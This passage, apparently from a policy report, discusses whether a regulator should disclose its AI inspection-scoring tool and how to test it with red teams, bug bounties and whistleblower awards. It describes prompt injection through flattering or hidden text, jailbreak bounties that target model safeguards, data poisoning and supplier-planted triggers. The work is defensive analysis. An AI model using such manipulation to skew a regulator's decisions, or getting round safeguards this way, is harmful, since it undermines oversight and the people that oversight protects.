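| Features used | Learn which records matter | Can spot unlawful or irrelevant features | Get a list of what to change |
| Thresholds | Learn how close they are to an inspection | Can check that similar cases get similar treatment | Learn how far to lower a score |
| Model weights | Can check their own score | Can measure the effect of each feature | Get a perfect copy to rehearse on |
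| Training data | May lose confidential records | Can find gaps and bias | Learn which past violators inspectors caught, and how |
| Test results | Get some reassurance | Can check the authority's claims | Learn which tricks work |
| Error rates | Learn how often the tool wrongly flags people | Can compare the tool with random selection | Gain little, unless the rates show where the tool is weak |

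Purpose, legal basis and overall error rates are easy to publish. Features, thresholds and weights are harder, because the same information helps all three groups. An agency can often publish the code that handles logins and documents while withholding the weights file. In a simple points system, however, the code may contain the whole formula.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of his principle is that a system should stay safe even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a cipher that everyone has learned takes much longer.

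The principle applies well to most of the software around an AI model. Anyone can know how a digital signature works, as long as the signer's key stays secret. If publishing the login system's source code would let a stranger in, the agency needs to fix that flaw anyway, because its suppliers and former staff already know the code.

A scoring rule is different because it has no key. If a plant learns that the tool adds points for vague safety notes, it can rewrite its notes without breaking into anything. The agency can replace the formula, but the new one will probably resemble the old one because it has to predict the same violations from mostly the same records. A secret threshold is a poor substitute for a key because firms can estimate it from who gets inspected.

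Among the defences against hidden text, comparing a file's stored text with a picture of the page works even if everyone knows about it, but a list of suspicious phrases loses most of its value once an attacker has read it.

Random selection is the closest thing a scoring tool has to a cryptographic key, because no one can predict the next draw even when the method is public. The protection is only partial, because a plant that lowers its score is still less likely to be selected.

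### What outsiders found in Swiss Post's code

Swiss Post's electronic voting system provides some of the best evidence for publishing code. In February 2019 Swiss Post released the source code, as the law required, and offered up to CHF150,000 for major vulnerabilities (Tech Monitor, 2019). Official access required accepting an agreement, but the system's developer, Scytl (2019), soon noticed unofficial copies elsewhere. An authority that shares code with many people under an agreement should therefore expect leaks.

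The system shuffles encrypted votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter, then produces a mathematical proof that the shuffle changed no votes. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that an election authority that knew certain secret values could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed. Several earlier audits had missed this flaw. They found three critical flaws in all and declined any reward, according to PortSwigger's *Until we can get beyond foolish publicity stunts*.

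Over the same weeks, hackers attacked the running system in an official intrusion test. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) reports that none of them got into the ballot box. But the errors in the code led Swiss Post to suspend the system. If it had run only the intrusion test, Swiss Post might have concluded that the system was ready.

One of the flaws also affected the system that Switzerland was already using, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*. The Open Privacy Research Society's *Research into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities* describes how the Australian state of New South Wales had to install an emergency patch during an election.

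Keeping the code secret would have done little to prevent abuse of the shuffle flaw. An ordinary outsider couldn't have exploited the flaw without the secret values, and a dishonest insider might have had both the values and the code.

In 2021 Swiss Post published all the core security components of its e-voting system and opened a bug bounty with no end date, according to its *Publications and source code*. About 3,400 people attacked the system in a four-week public test in 2022, and none got in. After what happened in 2019, years of expert code review are more reassuring than that result.

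Experience with election software is a poor guide to whether an agency should publish its scoring rules, because voters gain nothing from knowing how the software counts votes. Elections also attract skilled volunteers, whereas few cryptographers will review a waste agency's code for free.

### SyRI and the cost of secrecy

The Dutch government refused to disclose SyRI's risk model or indicators because citizens who knew them could adjust their conduct. SyRI combined government records to find people with a higher risk of benefit, tax or labour-law fraud, and the law allowed it to use 17 categories of data. The model gave points for each risk indicator, and only people who scored above a cut-off could become the subject of a risk report.

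The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a compelling aim, but because of the secrecy, they could not check the government's defence. They could not confirm that SyRI was, as officials described it, a simple decision tree that compared existing records. They also could not tell how officials had validated the indicators, or whether the safeguards against bias toward poor people and immigrants were good enough. The authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts" and could keep a risk report for two years without telling the person concerned.

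The court objected to the lack of insight into the model "without further legal safeguards to compensate", but it did not ban secret scoring, and it rejected a request to make the government hand over the risk models. An independent reviewer with full access might have been one such safeguard. SyRI had only an advisory body, whose members came from organisations with an interest in fighting fraud and whose advice was not binding.

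A company has a weaker claim to private life than a person, so a tool that scores plants might survive a similar challenge. In practice, though, the agency, like the government, still couldn't prove its model works without showing it to someone.

### Recent decisions in France, Britain and Spain

France's family benefits fund, Cnaf, has published a model it still uses. Since January 2026 the model has helped choose which households to check, by identifying files likely to contain an overpayment of more than €600 over six months. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) lists the variables and announces the release of the code and weights. The fund had refused to release the previous version's code, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). A memo by the union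 CGT Finances quotes the argument for secrecy, which was that fraudsters who knew the criteria could build false files around them.

The published variables suggest that danger is smaller than it sounds. Many come from the fund's own records, such as the benefits a household received over the past year, or are hard to change, such as having a child over 19. Claimants can more easily manipulate how often, and by how much, they lower the pre-filled income figures in their declarations. A cheat who knows this can make smaller reductions, but then gains less. Honest claimants may suffer more, if they leave a wrong figure in place to avoid a check.

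The score also accounted for only 6.5% of the 2.5 million checks the fund's inspectors carried out in 2024. Other checks follow from inconsistencies, tip-offs or random selection, so a household that learned to beat the score could still be caught. This makes France's decision less risky than it would be for an agency that relied on one score alone.

Critics made use of the published model within weeks. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations are challenging the algorithm in France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) uses the new variables to argue that the model still discriminates. It also complains that the fund was defending the secrecy of its current code in court five days after publishing it. An authority that publishes a model should expect such challenges and look for unlawful features before its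 critics do.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, went to the other extreme. In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research, asked whether the team checking such claims used language models. HMRC first said that it held relevant information but would not release it, then argued that it should neither confirm nor deny holding any, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025). ACCA's *Landmark ruling goes against HMRC* reports that the information regulator agreed that an answer could help fraudulent claimants. A tribunal overturned the regulator's decision in August 2025. HMRC's argument was weak, because a fraudster learns very little about what to write from knowing that a tax office uses a language model. Honest claimants have a good reason to ask, since their applications may contain trade secrets.

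In Spain, the dispute was about BOSCO, software that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. After BOSCO turned down people who seemed to qualify, including a widowed pensioner, the non-profit Civio asked for the code. A court refused in 2024, upholding a government report that claimed releasing the code would let outsiders attack the system, mine cryptocurrency and even reach tax data, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024). In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the code's release.

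According to FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), the Supreme Court reasoned that openness can offset the added security risk because it encourages officials to design software carefully and lets independent experts find weaknesses. This is close to Kerckhoffs's reasoning, and it suits BOSCO well because the conditions for the discount are already public law, and a household that arranges to meet them is entitled to the money. The ruling is a weaker guide for inspection scores, which have no such public conditions. Even so, an agency should prepare for a possible court order to publish.

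### The case for secrecy and Karanicolas's test

The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), an essay by the data scientist Eli Talbert, makes the strongest case against publishing decision criteria. It distinguishes showing a system to regulators and auditors from showing its criteria to the people it evaluates. The second is risky when three conditions hold:

- The people or firms have a strong incentive to improve their result.
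- They have the technical ability to work out how inputs affect it.
- The system measures something different from the outcome it is meant to achieve.

Under these conditions, firms can adapt faster than an institution can change its algorithm, and they come to treat the published criteria as the real rule. Talbert's examples are credit scores and search rankings, which have both created industries that raise the score without improving what it measures. A tool that chooses which plants to inspect usually meets all three conditions.

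The second condition also weakens the argument. Firms that can work out how a system behaves will learn much of a secret rule anyway, especially through advisers with many clients. Secrecy therefore delays gaming and makes it more expensive, but it also favors firms with good advisers. The value of the delay depends on how quickly the agency can change the rule.

Talbert accepts that withholding criteria makes individual decisions harder to challenge. He proposes stronger auditing, reporting duties and rights of appeal as a remedy. That works only if the auditors are competent and independent, which SyRI's advisory body wasn't.

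Karanicolas proposes that an agency decide item by item, withholding information only if its release would clearly harm the effective administration of justice and that harm outweighs the public interest in release. At a minimum, the agency should publish its risk assessments and related documents.

HMRC's refusal would probably fail the first part of the test, because the harm was far from clear. Withholding the weights of a model built on easily faked features could pass, but the second part might still require their release. This could happen if, for example, the tool kept sending inspectors to small, well-run plants and nobody could explain why.

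The test leaves open who applies it. An agency that decides what to withhold about its own tool has a conflict of interest, since the documents that would help someone cheat may also reveal that the tool doesn't work. The agency should give written reasons for each item it withholds, and an outside body should be able to overrule it.

### Four middle routes

Vetted reviewers can see the whole tool under a duty of confidentiality. The Regulatory Review points to the US Census Bureau's research data centers, where approved researchers study restricted data in a secure environment without taking it away. The main drawback is that few people look. Suppose a paid expert has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw and a casual reader has a 2% chance. If all of them work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is:

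- five experts: 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%
- 20 casual readers: 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%
- 200 casual readers: 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 98%

Judging by these percentages, which are invented, publication seems to work better for a national voting system than for an obscure inspection tool. For most regulators, paying five good reviewers is probably a better investment than publication.

Reviewers who also advise supervised firms could sell what they learn, so the agency should exclude them and bar other reviewers from advising those firms for a few years after the review. The agency shouldn't be able to stop reviewers from publishing criticism. A fair agreement lets them publish their conclusions immediately and the technical details of any flaw after a fixed period, such as 90 days, even if the agency hasn't fixed it.

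Delayed release means publishing a model after the agency has replaced it. This lets critics check past decisions, but it protects the new model only if the two differ substantially. If 10 of 12 features stay the same, the old formula is a good guide to the new one. Delay works better for software flaws, because details of a flaw are useless to attackers once the agency has installed the repair. A delayed release comes too late for a firm that needs the information to contest a current decision.

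The third option is to publish the method and choose cases partly at random. France's family benefits fund may have to consider purely random checks, since its ethics committee noted that debate about them would be hard to avoid (Cnaf, 2025). Partly random selection makes it safer to publish the features. Publishing the exact weights would still make the tool easier to game, so the chance of selection would need to rise less steeply with the risk score.

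An agency can also publish the results of an independent audit instead of the tool itself. Knowing that the tool misses 10% of violations gives a plant little help in evading it. If the report adds that the tool misses 40% of violations involving liquid waste, the plant learns which violations are more likely to go undetected. The agency should publish the overall figure at once and the breakdown after it has fixed the weakness, with a deadline so that it can't use the repair as an excuse to withhold the breakdown forever. Audit results show whether the tool works on average, but they don't help a particular plant understand its own score.

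These routes work best together. Publishing audit results adds little security risk and suits almost every tool, while review by vetted outsiders is most important for the parts that stay secret.

### A decision procedure for the waste agency

Suppose the hazardous-waste agency has a tool that scores 10,000 plants on 12 features and uses the scores to set each plant's chance of inspection. The agency could decide what to open in this order:

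1. **Publish what manipulators can't use.** This covers the tool's purpose, legal basis, risk assessment and overall error rates.
2. **Sort the features.** Inspectors find seven that are hard to fake, such as disposal-site weights and past violations, and the agency publishes these.
3. **Try to remove the other five.** Without three of them, including the wording of safety notes, the tool's catch rate falls only from 90% to 89%, so the agency drops them. The other two detect figures that are too smooth or that repeat last year's, and the tool catches far fewer false reports without them.
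4. **Apply Karanicolas's test to those two.** The harm from release is clear, because a plant could remove these traces in minutes. The public interest in release is modest, because the features only affect who gets an inspection and an honest plant can show its records to the inspector. The agency withholds both, gives its reasons to an outside body and sets a date to reconsider.
5. **Decide about weights and thresholds.** The agency says whether each published feature raises or lowers the score, but it withholds the exact weights to make rehearsal harder. The lottery has no single threshold to hide, so the agency publishes the lowest and highest chances of inspection.
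6. **Prepare the code.** Specialists look for flaws and remove passwords, weights and the two secret checks. The agency repairs what they find and publishes the rest.
7. **Summarise the training data.** The filings are confidential, so the agency publishes only the years covered, the number of plants and the share that inspectors visited.
8. **Give vetted reviewers everything.** They also see the full test results, including the tricks that worked, and report publicly on whether the secret parts are lawful and useful.
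9. **Set a date for releasing old versions.** The agency publishes the weights of a retired model after two years, unless the reviewers agree that they would still reveal too much about the current one.

Beyond this general information, a plant that faces a penalty must be able to see the evidence against it. That evidence should come from the inspection rather than from the score.

The agency should then watch how plants respond. If scores fall after publication but random audits keep finding as many violations as before, plants are probably gaming the published features. This signal is slow because the audits cover few violators. If 2% of plants commit serious violations, 500 random audits a year would cover only about 10 violators, and chance alone could easily shift that number by three or more. Comparing the plants' own figures with disposal records would give an earlier warning.

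Firms can't be made to forget a feature once it is published, so when the agency is unsure about one, it should first show it only to vetted reviewers. It can publish the feature later, once the reviewers have tried to game it and failed.

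## Testing by red teams and bug bounties

An authority can test whether people can fool its tool by paying someone to try. In a red-team exercise, hired or internal testers attack the tool with permission, usually for a few weeks, and earn the same whether or not they succeed. In a bug bounty, the authority makes a standing offer to outsiders and pays only for the flaws they report. A vulnerability disclosure policy, which is cheaper than either, tells outsiders how to report a flaw and promises not to take legal action against them for looking for one, but it usually offers no money.

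Red teaming and bug bounties come from ordinary software security, where people mostly agree on what a flaw is. For example, if a stranger can read the waste agency's inspection list, the agency has a flaw to fix. It is harder to tell whether a plant's risk score of 58 reveals a flaw, because the score could be the result of manipulation or a reasonable judgment.

### What counts as a bug in a judgment

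For a tool that scores or recommends, a bug can be defined as a reproducible change in outcome that the facts do not justify. For example, a tester submits two reports about the same invented plant. Both give 50 tonnes of hazardous waste, the same disposal site and the same past violations, but one adds a paragraph praising the plant's safety culture. Suppose the agency inspects plants that score 60 or more. If the plain report scores 72 and the one with the praise scores 55, the tester has found a bug. A trick that pushes an honest plant above 60 also counts, because a rival could use it against the plant.

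A language model's answers vary, so the tester has to run both reports many times. OpenAI (2026) accepts a prompt injection in its safety bounty only if it works at least 50% of the time. That excludes flukes, but it is too strict for a regulator. If escaping an inspection is worth €40,000 and the trick costs nothing, one that works one time in five is worth €8,000 on average to every plant that tries it. The agency could accept any trick that clearly beats chance over 50 runs, and pay more for those that work more often.

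Changing 50 tonnes to 5 also lowers the score, but the tool has responded correctly to the figure it received. Unless the bounty rules exclude this, anyone could claim a reward by typing a smaller number. If the tool should have checked the figure against the disposal site's records and didn't, that failure is a bug.

Some reports will be complaints about policy, such as a tester's view that liquid waste deserves a higher score. The agency should pass these to the staff who set the rules. To limit arguments about the rest, inspectors should write down the right outcome for each test case before anyone attacks the tool.

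### Running a red-team exercise

The threat model determines the scope of the exercise. For example, the waste agency might ask its red team to get a violating plant past the tool, obtain next month's inspection list, and change a threshold without a second signature. The team should include someone who has prepared filings for plants. It should start with only the information a plant would have, and later receive the tool's features and thresholds, which a former official would know. One named official must be able to stop the exercise at any time.

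Most of the testing should happen on a copy of the tool, with invented plants. The US Defense Department took this approach when it tested three language models for use in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and analysts used fictional cases instead of patient data when they asked the models to summarise records and give medical advice, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025). They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, which the department planned to turn into standard tests for future suppliers. The department did not name the models and gave few details of the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 800 were serious.

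The copy needs the same model version, standing instructions and checks as the real tool, or the results may not carry over. The team should also read the code, because Swiss Post's code reviewers found flaws that attackers on the running system had missed. A copy cannot show whether staff would notice an intruder or refuse an improper request. The agency has to test that on the real system, with written permission from its head and only a few people told about the test. Afterwards, staff must delete any plants invented for the test from the live records so that the model doesn't learn from them.

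The exercise should produce a success rate as well as a list of tricks. Suppose inspectors invent 20 plants that violate the rules, and the tool catches 18. The team applies its best trick to those 18, and 9 escape. The trick's success rate is 50%, which the agency can put into the earlier formula for missed violators. But with 18 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 74%. About 100 cases would narrow it to between 40% and 60%, and software can produce that many by varying the details of a few invented plants. A firm with more time than the red team may still evade the tool more often.

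The agency then grades each flaw by severity. Anthropic published a useful draft scale in 2026 for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, in this case those against cyberattacks. Staff score each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
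- how easily others could find it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Staff can raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. The waste agency could replace the first point with how much the outcome changes and the second with how many plants could use the trick. The rule against lowering a level is worth copying, since the people who grade a flaw may also have to fix it.

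The agency should set two deadlines for a serious flaw, perhaps three days to limit the harm and 90 days to repair the tool. In the safety-culture example, inspectors could read every report that contains such a paragraph until engineers stop it from affecting the score. Someone who didn't write the repair should then repeat the attack with different wording, because the repair may block only the original phrase without fixing the cause. The agency should add the attack to the fixed test cases it runs after every change, and publish the details once the repair has passed testing.

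### Inviting outsiders

Since 2021, US civilian federal agencies have had to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy under *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued in September 2020. Each policy must name the systems in scope, describe the testing it allows and accept anonymous reports. By September 2022, the policies had to cover every system reachable from the internet, which should include any portal for regulatory filings.

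The directive gives testers more protection than many companies do. An agency must promise not to recommend or pursue legal action over good-faith research. The agency can't limit testing to vetted people or stop testers from telling others about a flaw, though it can ask them to allow a reasonable time for a response first. It must also set target times for acknowledging, assessing and resolving reports, and report how many valid ones are still open after 90 days.

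It is less clear whether the directive covers manipulated judgments. It defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation. A hidden instruction that changes a score probably fits this definition, but a flattering paragraph might not. An agency should therefore state that both are in scope.

The agency also has to say where people may test. Submitting an invented report through the live portal could be a false statement to the government, which is a crime, and the agency might send an inspector to a plant that doesn't exist. The legal promise should allow invented filings only on the test copy. The promise can't bind the company that supplies the model, so the agency needs that company's consent to the testing in the contract.

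A test copy given to outsiders is also an ideal place for a firm to rehearse its filing, a problem most bounties don't have. Banning supervised firms would not keep them out if testers can use pseudonyms. A reasonable compromise is a public bounty for the portal and document-reading software, and an invitation-only bounty with identity checks for the scoring model.

Every claim should come with evidence that the agency can check quickly. In *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, the security firm SRLabs recommends demanding something falsifiable, such as a minimal example that triggers the flaw. For a scoring tool, this would be the pair of reports and a few sentences on why they deserve the same outcome. Software can run both reports 50 times and reject the claim if the difference doesn't appear. A person then only has to decide whether the facts justify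 the difference, which is much less work than checking a claim about ordinary code. To keep people from using the claim form to rehearse manipulation, the agency should tell them whether the difference appeared but not the scores, and limit how many claims each person can submit per month.

### What government bounties have found

The Defense Department has the longest public record. Its first bounty, Hack the Pentagon in 2016, received a report 13 minutes after it opened. About 1,400 people signed up and sent 1,189 reports, of which 138 (12%) described valid and unique flaws. Security Affairs lists the payments for that bounty and the Army and Air Force bounties, and The Record lists those for Hack U.S., a week-long event in 2022.

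| Programme | Accepted reports | Paid to testers | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon | 138 | about $75,000 | $540 |
| Hack the Army | 118 | about $100,000 | $850 |
| Hack the Air Force | 207 | $130,000 | $630 |
| Hack U.S. | 349 | $110,000 | $320 |

These prices are low for flaws in military systems, but they exclude much of the cost. Hack the Pentagon cost $150,000 in total, twice what the testers received. The programmes may also have counted flaws differently, since The Record calls the 349 reports "actionable" but does not say that each described a separate flaw.

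Many people report flaws without payment. The US Department of Defense's disclosure programme offers no money, but it has processed more than 50,000 reports since November 2016, according to DC3, the cyber crime centre that runs it. A regulator should therefore publish a disclosure policy before it budgets for prizes.

Nearly all of this concerns websites and networks, where flaws are easy to recognise. In early 2024 the department extended the idea to AI with a month-long bounty for bias in language models, described in Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). The medical exercise is the closer parallel to testing a regulatory tool, because its testers could recognise a right answer.

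### What AI companies have paid for

OpenAI's first attempt, a 2022 contest for feedback on ChatGPT, drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. According to Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, one researcher thought that none of the entries taught OpenAI anything valuable, mainly because of mistakes in the contest's setup. The researcher would now ask each entrant for a set of examples of one specific weakness.

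Anthropic defined success more strictly, challenging testers to find a single method, a "universal jailbreak", that would make a protected Claude model answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on this over two months, for a prize of up to $15,000, and nobody succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week, with eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but then four entrants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000, about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours that 339 testers put in.

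The two results aren't directly comparable because Anthropic had changed the system so that it refused fewer harmless requests, and because software graded each attempt in the public test immediately, giving participants feedback that a real attacker would not have. Still, a regulator shouldn't treat one fruitless bounty as proof that its tool is secure, especially after changing the tool. The grading software also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of the submissions, and 0.26% would have had a different outcome with a better grader. If a regulator lets software reject claims, a person should recheck a sample.

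Later programmes offer similar sums:

- Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system, in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.
- Its standing programme pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak and gives testers a free copy of the current model and safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.
- OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got past the safeguards on all five of its biology questions.
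- OpenAI's broader safety bounty, launched in March 2026, pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

Anthropic requires participants in its standing programme to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even flaws the company has already fixed. That may suit a company worried about biological weapons, but a public authority should give testers the same right to publish that its vetted reviewers have. Rethink Priorities warns that a private programme can keep findings secret that testers would otherwise have made public.

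### What a trial would cost

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimates that a trial bounty for AI safety would cost $50,000 to $500,000 and take one to six months of a project manager's time. It thinks such trials are worthwhile but expects them to achieve less than bounties for ordinary software, mainly because developers can't fix AI systems as quickly. It also thinks a single report will rarely improve a model's safety, although many reports can show which kinds of attack are common.

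The estimate is for tests of powerful general models, and the research dates from 2023. A regulator could spend less, because it can invite 20 people to attack one narrow tool and doesn't need to guard against testers producing dangerous instructions. But it would have to pay inspectors to write the test cases, and checking reports takes more work than it did in 2023. A cost near the lower figure seems plausible for the waste agency, but nobody has published the cost of a bounty on a regulator's scoring model.

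### The end of curl's bounty

The free program curl transfers data on billions of devices, and a small team maintains it. Its bug bounty, which began in 2019, paid just over $100,000 for reports of 87 confirmed flaws. The founder, Daniel Stenberg, explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) why the team stopped paying at the end of January 2026. The share of reports that described real flaws fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg blames AI-written junk, worse work by human reporters and people who wanted to exaggerate flaws rather than help fix them.

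He suspected that the money attracted much of the junk. But other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, saw no meaningful increase in reports, and he couldn't say why curl suffered more.

In March curl returned to HackerOne, the bounty platform it had left, but still paid no rewards. By April the junk reports had stopped and about 15–16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Ending the payments may have helped, but AI tools were also improving, and many other projects told curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, that they saw the same trend.

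The better reports didn't reduce the workload, because they arrived at about twice the rate of 2025 and each real flaw needed a repair and a public notice. In May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, a number that had taken two months to arrive two years earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg describes spending almost all his days on security reports and worrying about his colleagues' health.

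The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports no known harm from the pause, though Stenberg wrote it too soon afterward to be sure. In late October the team began handling minor flaws in public so that more people could help. Stenberg acknowledges in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

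A regulator that offers money can expect a similar flood of claims. If each claim takes three hours to check, 100 claims a year take 300 hours, but 1,500 take 4,500 hours, or nearly three full-time jobs. Automatic checks of paired reports would remove many bad claims, but the regulator would still have to fix the flaws that valid claims identify. *The Tyranny of Optimization and the Stability of Automated Governments* (Moussouris, 2026) makes this point about the video software FFmpeg, whose developers received more valid AI-generated reports from Google than they could handle. The regulator should therefore budget for checking and repair before it sets the prizes, and announce in advance that it may pause the programme.

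### Flaws that nobody can patch

An engineer can often fix a flaw in ordinary code by changing a few lines, then confirm that the attack no longer works. If a model gives too much weight to confident writing, though, there is no line of code to correct. Its developer can retrain it or filter its inputs, but some versions of the attack may still work after either fix.

Old jailbreaks can also work on newer models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) gives counts from 0DIN, a company that runs a bounty for AI flaws. Of the jailbreaks 0DIN already knew, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Claude Fable 5, where testing ended early. Models have become harder to fool, but a regulator that changes models should test the new one against every attack it already knows.

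OpenAI's safety bounty favours flaws with clear, separate remedies and excludes general jailbreaks. A regulator's bounty could cover more, because a regulator can often work around a flaw it can't repair, either by no longer giving the model the text that misleads it or by having inspectors read the affected cases. If neither is practical, the regulator should stop using the tool for those cases. It should pay once for each kind of flaw, since further examples of a known weakness add little.

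### AI testers work for both sides

A good result from one security scan can be out of date within months. In early May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl and found a single minor flaw. A community search followed, and one later release fixed 18 flaws, including one that had been in the code for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used a new AI scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The curl team thought a successful attack was unlikely but shortened its release schedule by two weeks to deliver the fix.

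Attackers can use the same tools, as *High-Quality Chaos* points out, and may exploit flaws before maintainers have time to fix them. Stenberg also writes that as soon as curl announces fixes, researchers use AI to look for similar flaws and for gaps in the fixes.

The waste agency should run its own AI search on the test copy before it opens a bounty, so that it pays people only for flaws the search missed. It should repeat the search whenever a much stronger model comes out. Some commercial models may refuse to help. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 are meant to block red teaming and bug-bounty work along with real attacks, so the testers may need special access or a different model.

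### What €20,000 can buy

Suppose a chemical firm discovers that describing its waste in a certain way keeps inspectors away, which lets it skip treatment that would cost €2 million a year. The agency offers €20,000 for reporting such a flaw. The firm saves that much in less than four days, so it will keep quiet. Offering more than €2 million isn't realistic, and it would give firms a reason to search for flaws to sell.

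A researcher who owns no plant can't use the flaw, so a €20,000 reward may be enough for her. Once she reports it and the agency repairs it, the firm loses its advantage. The agency therefore only has to make the search worth her time. If the search takes 100 hours at €80 an hour and succeeds one time in five, it costs her €8,000 for an expected reward of €4,000, so she has no financial reason to try. If AI cuts the search to 20 hours, it costs her €1,600, which is less than the expected reward.

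She could also offer the flaw to the firm, which can afford to pay far more than the agency. The firm might report her, and she could become an accomplice to fraud, but some people will take that risk. An adviser who sells the trick to 50 clients for €5,000 each earns €250,000, so €20,000 won't tempt him either.

### Whistleblower awards

Whistleblower awards pay insiders a share of the penalties that result from their reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million, and in 2023 it awarded one person nearly $279 million. US courts can also give up to half of certain fines to people, often crew members, who report illegal pollution from ships.

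Suppose the chemical firm has used its trick for three years and the agency fines it €10 million. An employee who reported the trick would get €1 million to €3 million under the SEC's percentages, or 50 to 150 times the bounty. The agency pays nothing unless it collects the fine. The employee can also supply evidence that a researcher can't. A researcher can show that certain wording lowers the score, but an employee may have the email in which a manager asked for that wording and know where the untreated waste went.

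Awards can also deter firms from starting. If ten employees know about the trick and each has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The plant in the earlier inspection example had a 4% chance of exposure. If the trick saves €2 million a year, the fine has to exceed €50 million to deter the firm at 4%, but only about €5 million at 40%. This assumes that employees decide independently and that each report leads to a fine. A firm can lower the risk by telling fewer people.

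The main weakness of awards is that they depend on a penalty. A plant that lawfully splits into three companies pays no fine, so nobody earns a share for reporting it. The agency could offer a fixed sum for reports of lawful loopholes, but that would be a bounty, and the firm and its advisers would still earn more by keeping quiet. Awards therefore work better than bounties against gaming only when the gaming is illegal.

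Other problems are easier to manage. An insider may wait for the fine to grow before reporting, so the agency should reduce the award for unreasonable delay. Cases can take years, and an employee who reports may lose her job long before she receives an award. She needs legal protection from retaliation and a confidential way to report. Large awards also attract false accusations, so the agency must check the evidence before it acts. Most European countries protect whistleblowers but don't pay them, so an agency there would probably need a new law.

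### Which method suits which attack

The waste agency could start with internal testing and a disclosure policy, then hire a red team before it relies on the tool for real decisions. A bounty makes sense once the agency has fixed the problems the red team found and has staff to check claims. Whistleblower awards don't depend on the tool, so the agency can ask for the necessary law at any time.

The ratings in the table are judgments drawn from the evidence above, since nobody has compared all four methods on one regulatory tool.

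| Attack | Internal testing | Red team | Bug bounty | Whistleblower award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Good for known flaws | Good, and also tests how staff respond | Good for systems open to the internet | Weak, unless an insider helped |
| Prompt injection | Good, because software can try many versions | Good | Good, if each claim includes a paired test | Fair, because staff may know who inserted the text |
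| False data | Weak without outside records | Fair, because it shows which false figures pass the checks | Weak, because anyone can type a false number | Good, because employees know the true figure |
| Gaming | Fair, because staff know the features but not every trick | Good, if the team includes people who have advised firms | Fair, because researchers may report a trick but its users won't | Good if the gaming is illegal, otherwise weak |
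| Data poisoning | Good, because staff can compare the model before and after retraining | Fair, because the team needs a separate copy to retrain | Weak, because outsiders can't retrain the model | Fair, if people at the firm planned it |
| Supplier subversion | Fair, because tests can miss a hidden trigger | Fair, because the team can imitate a dishonest supplier | Weak, because outsiders rarely see the supplier's systems | Good, because the supplier's staff may be the only ones who know |

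## Detecting manipulation and correcting decisions

Even after thorough testing, some manipulated reports will get past the tool. Authorities often rely on an official to catch them by reviewing the tool's output. But the waste agency's officials mostly read the reports the tool flags and seldom open the ones it clears. When they do open a report, they may not notice that the tool is wrong.

### How often reviewers catch a wrong answer

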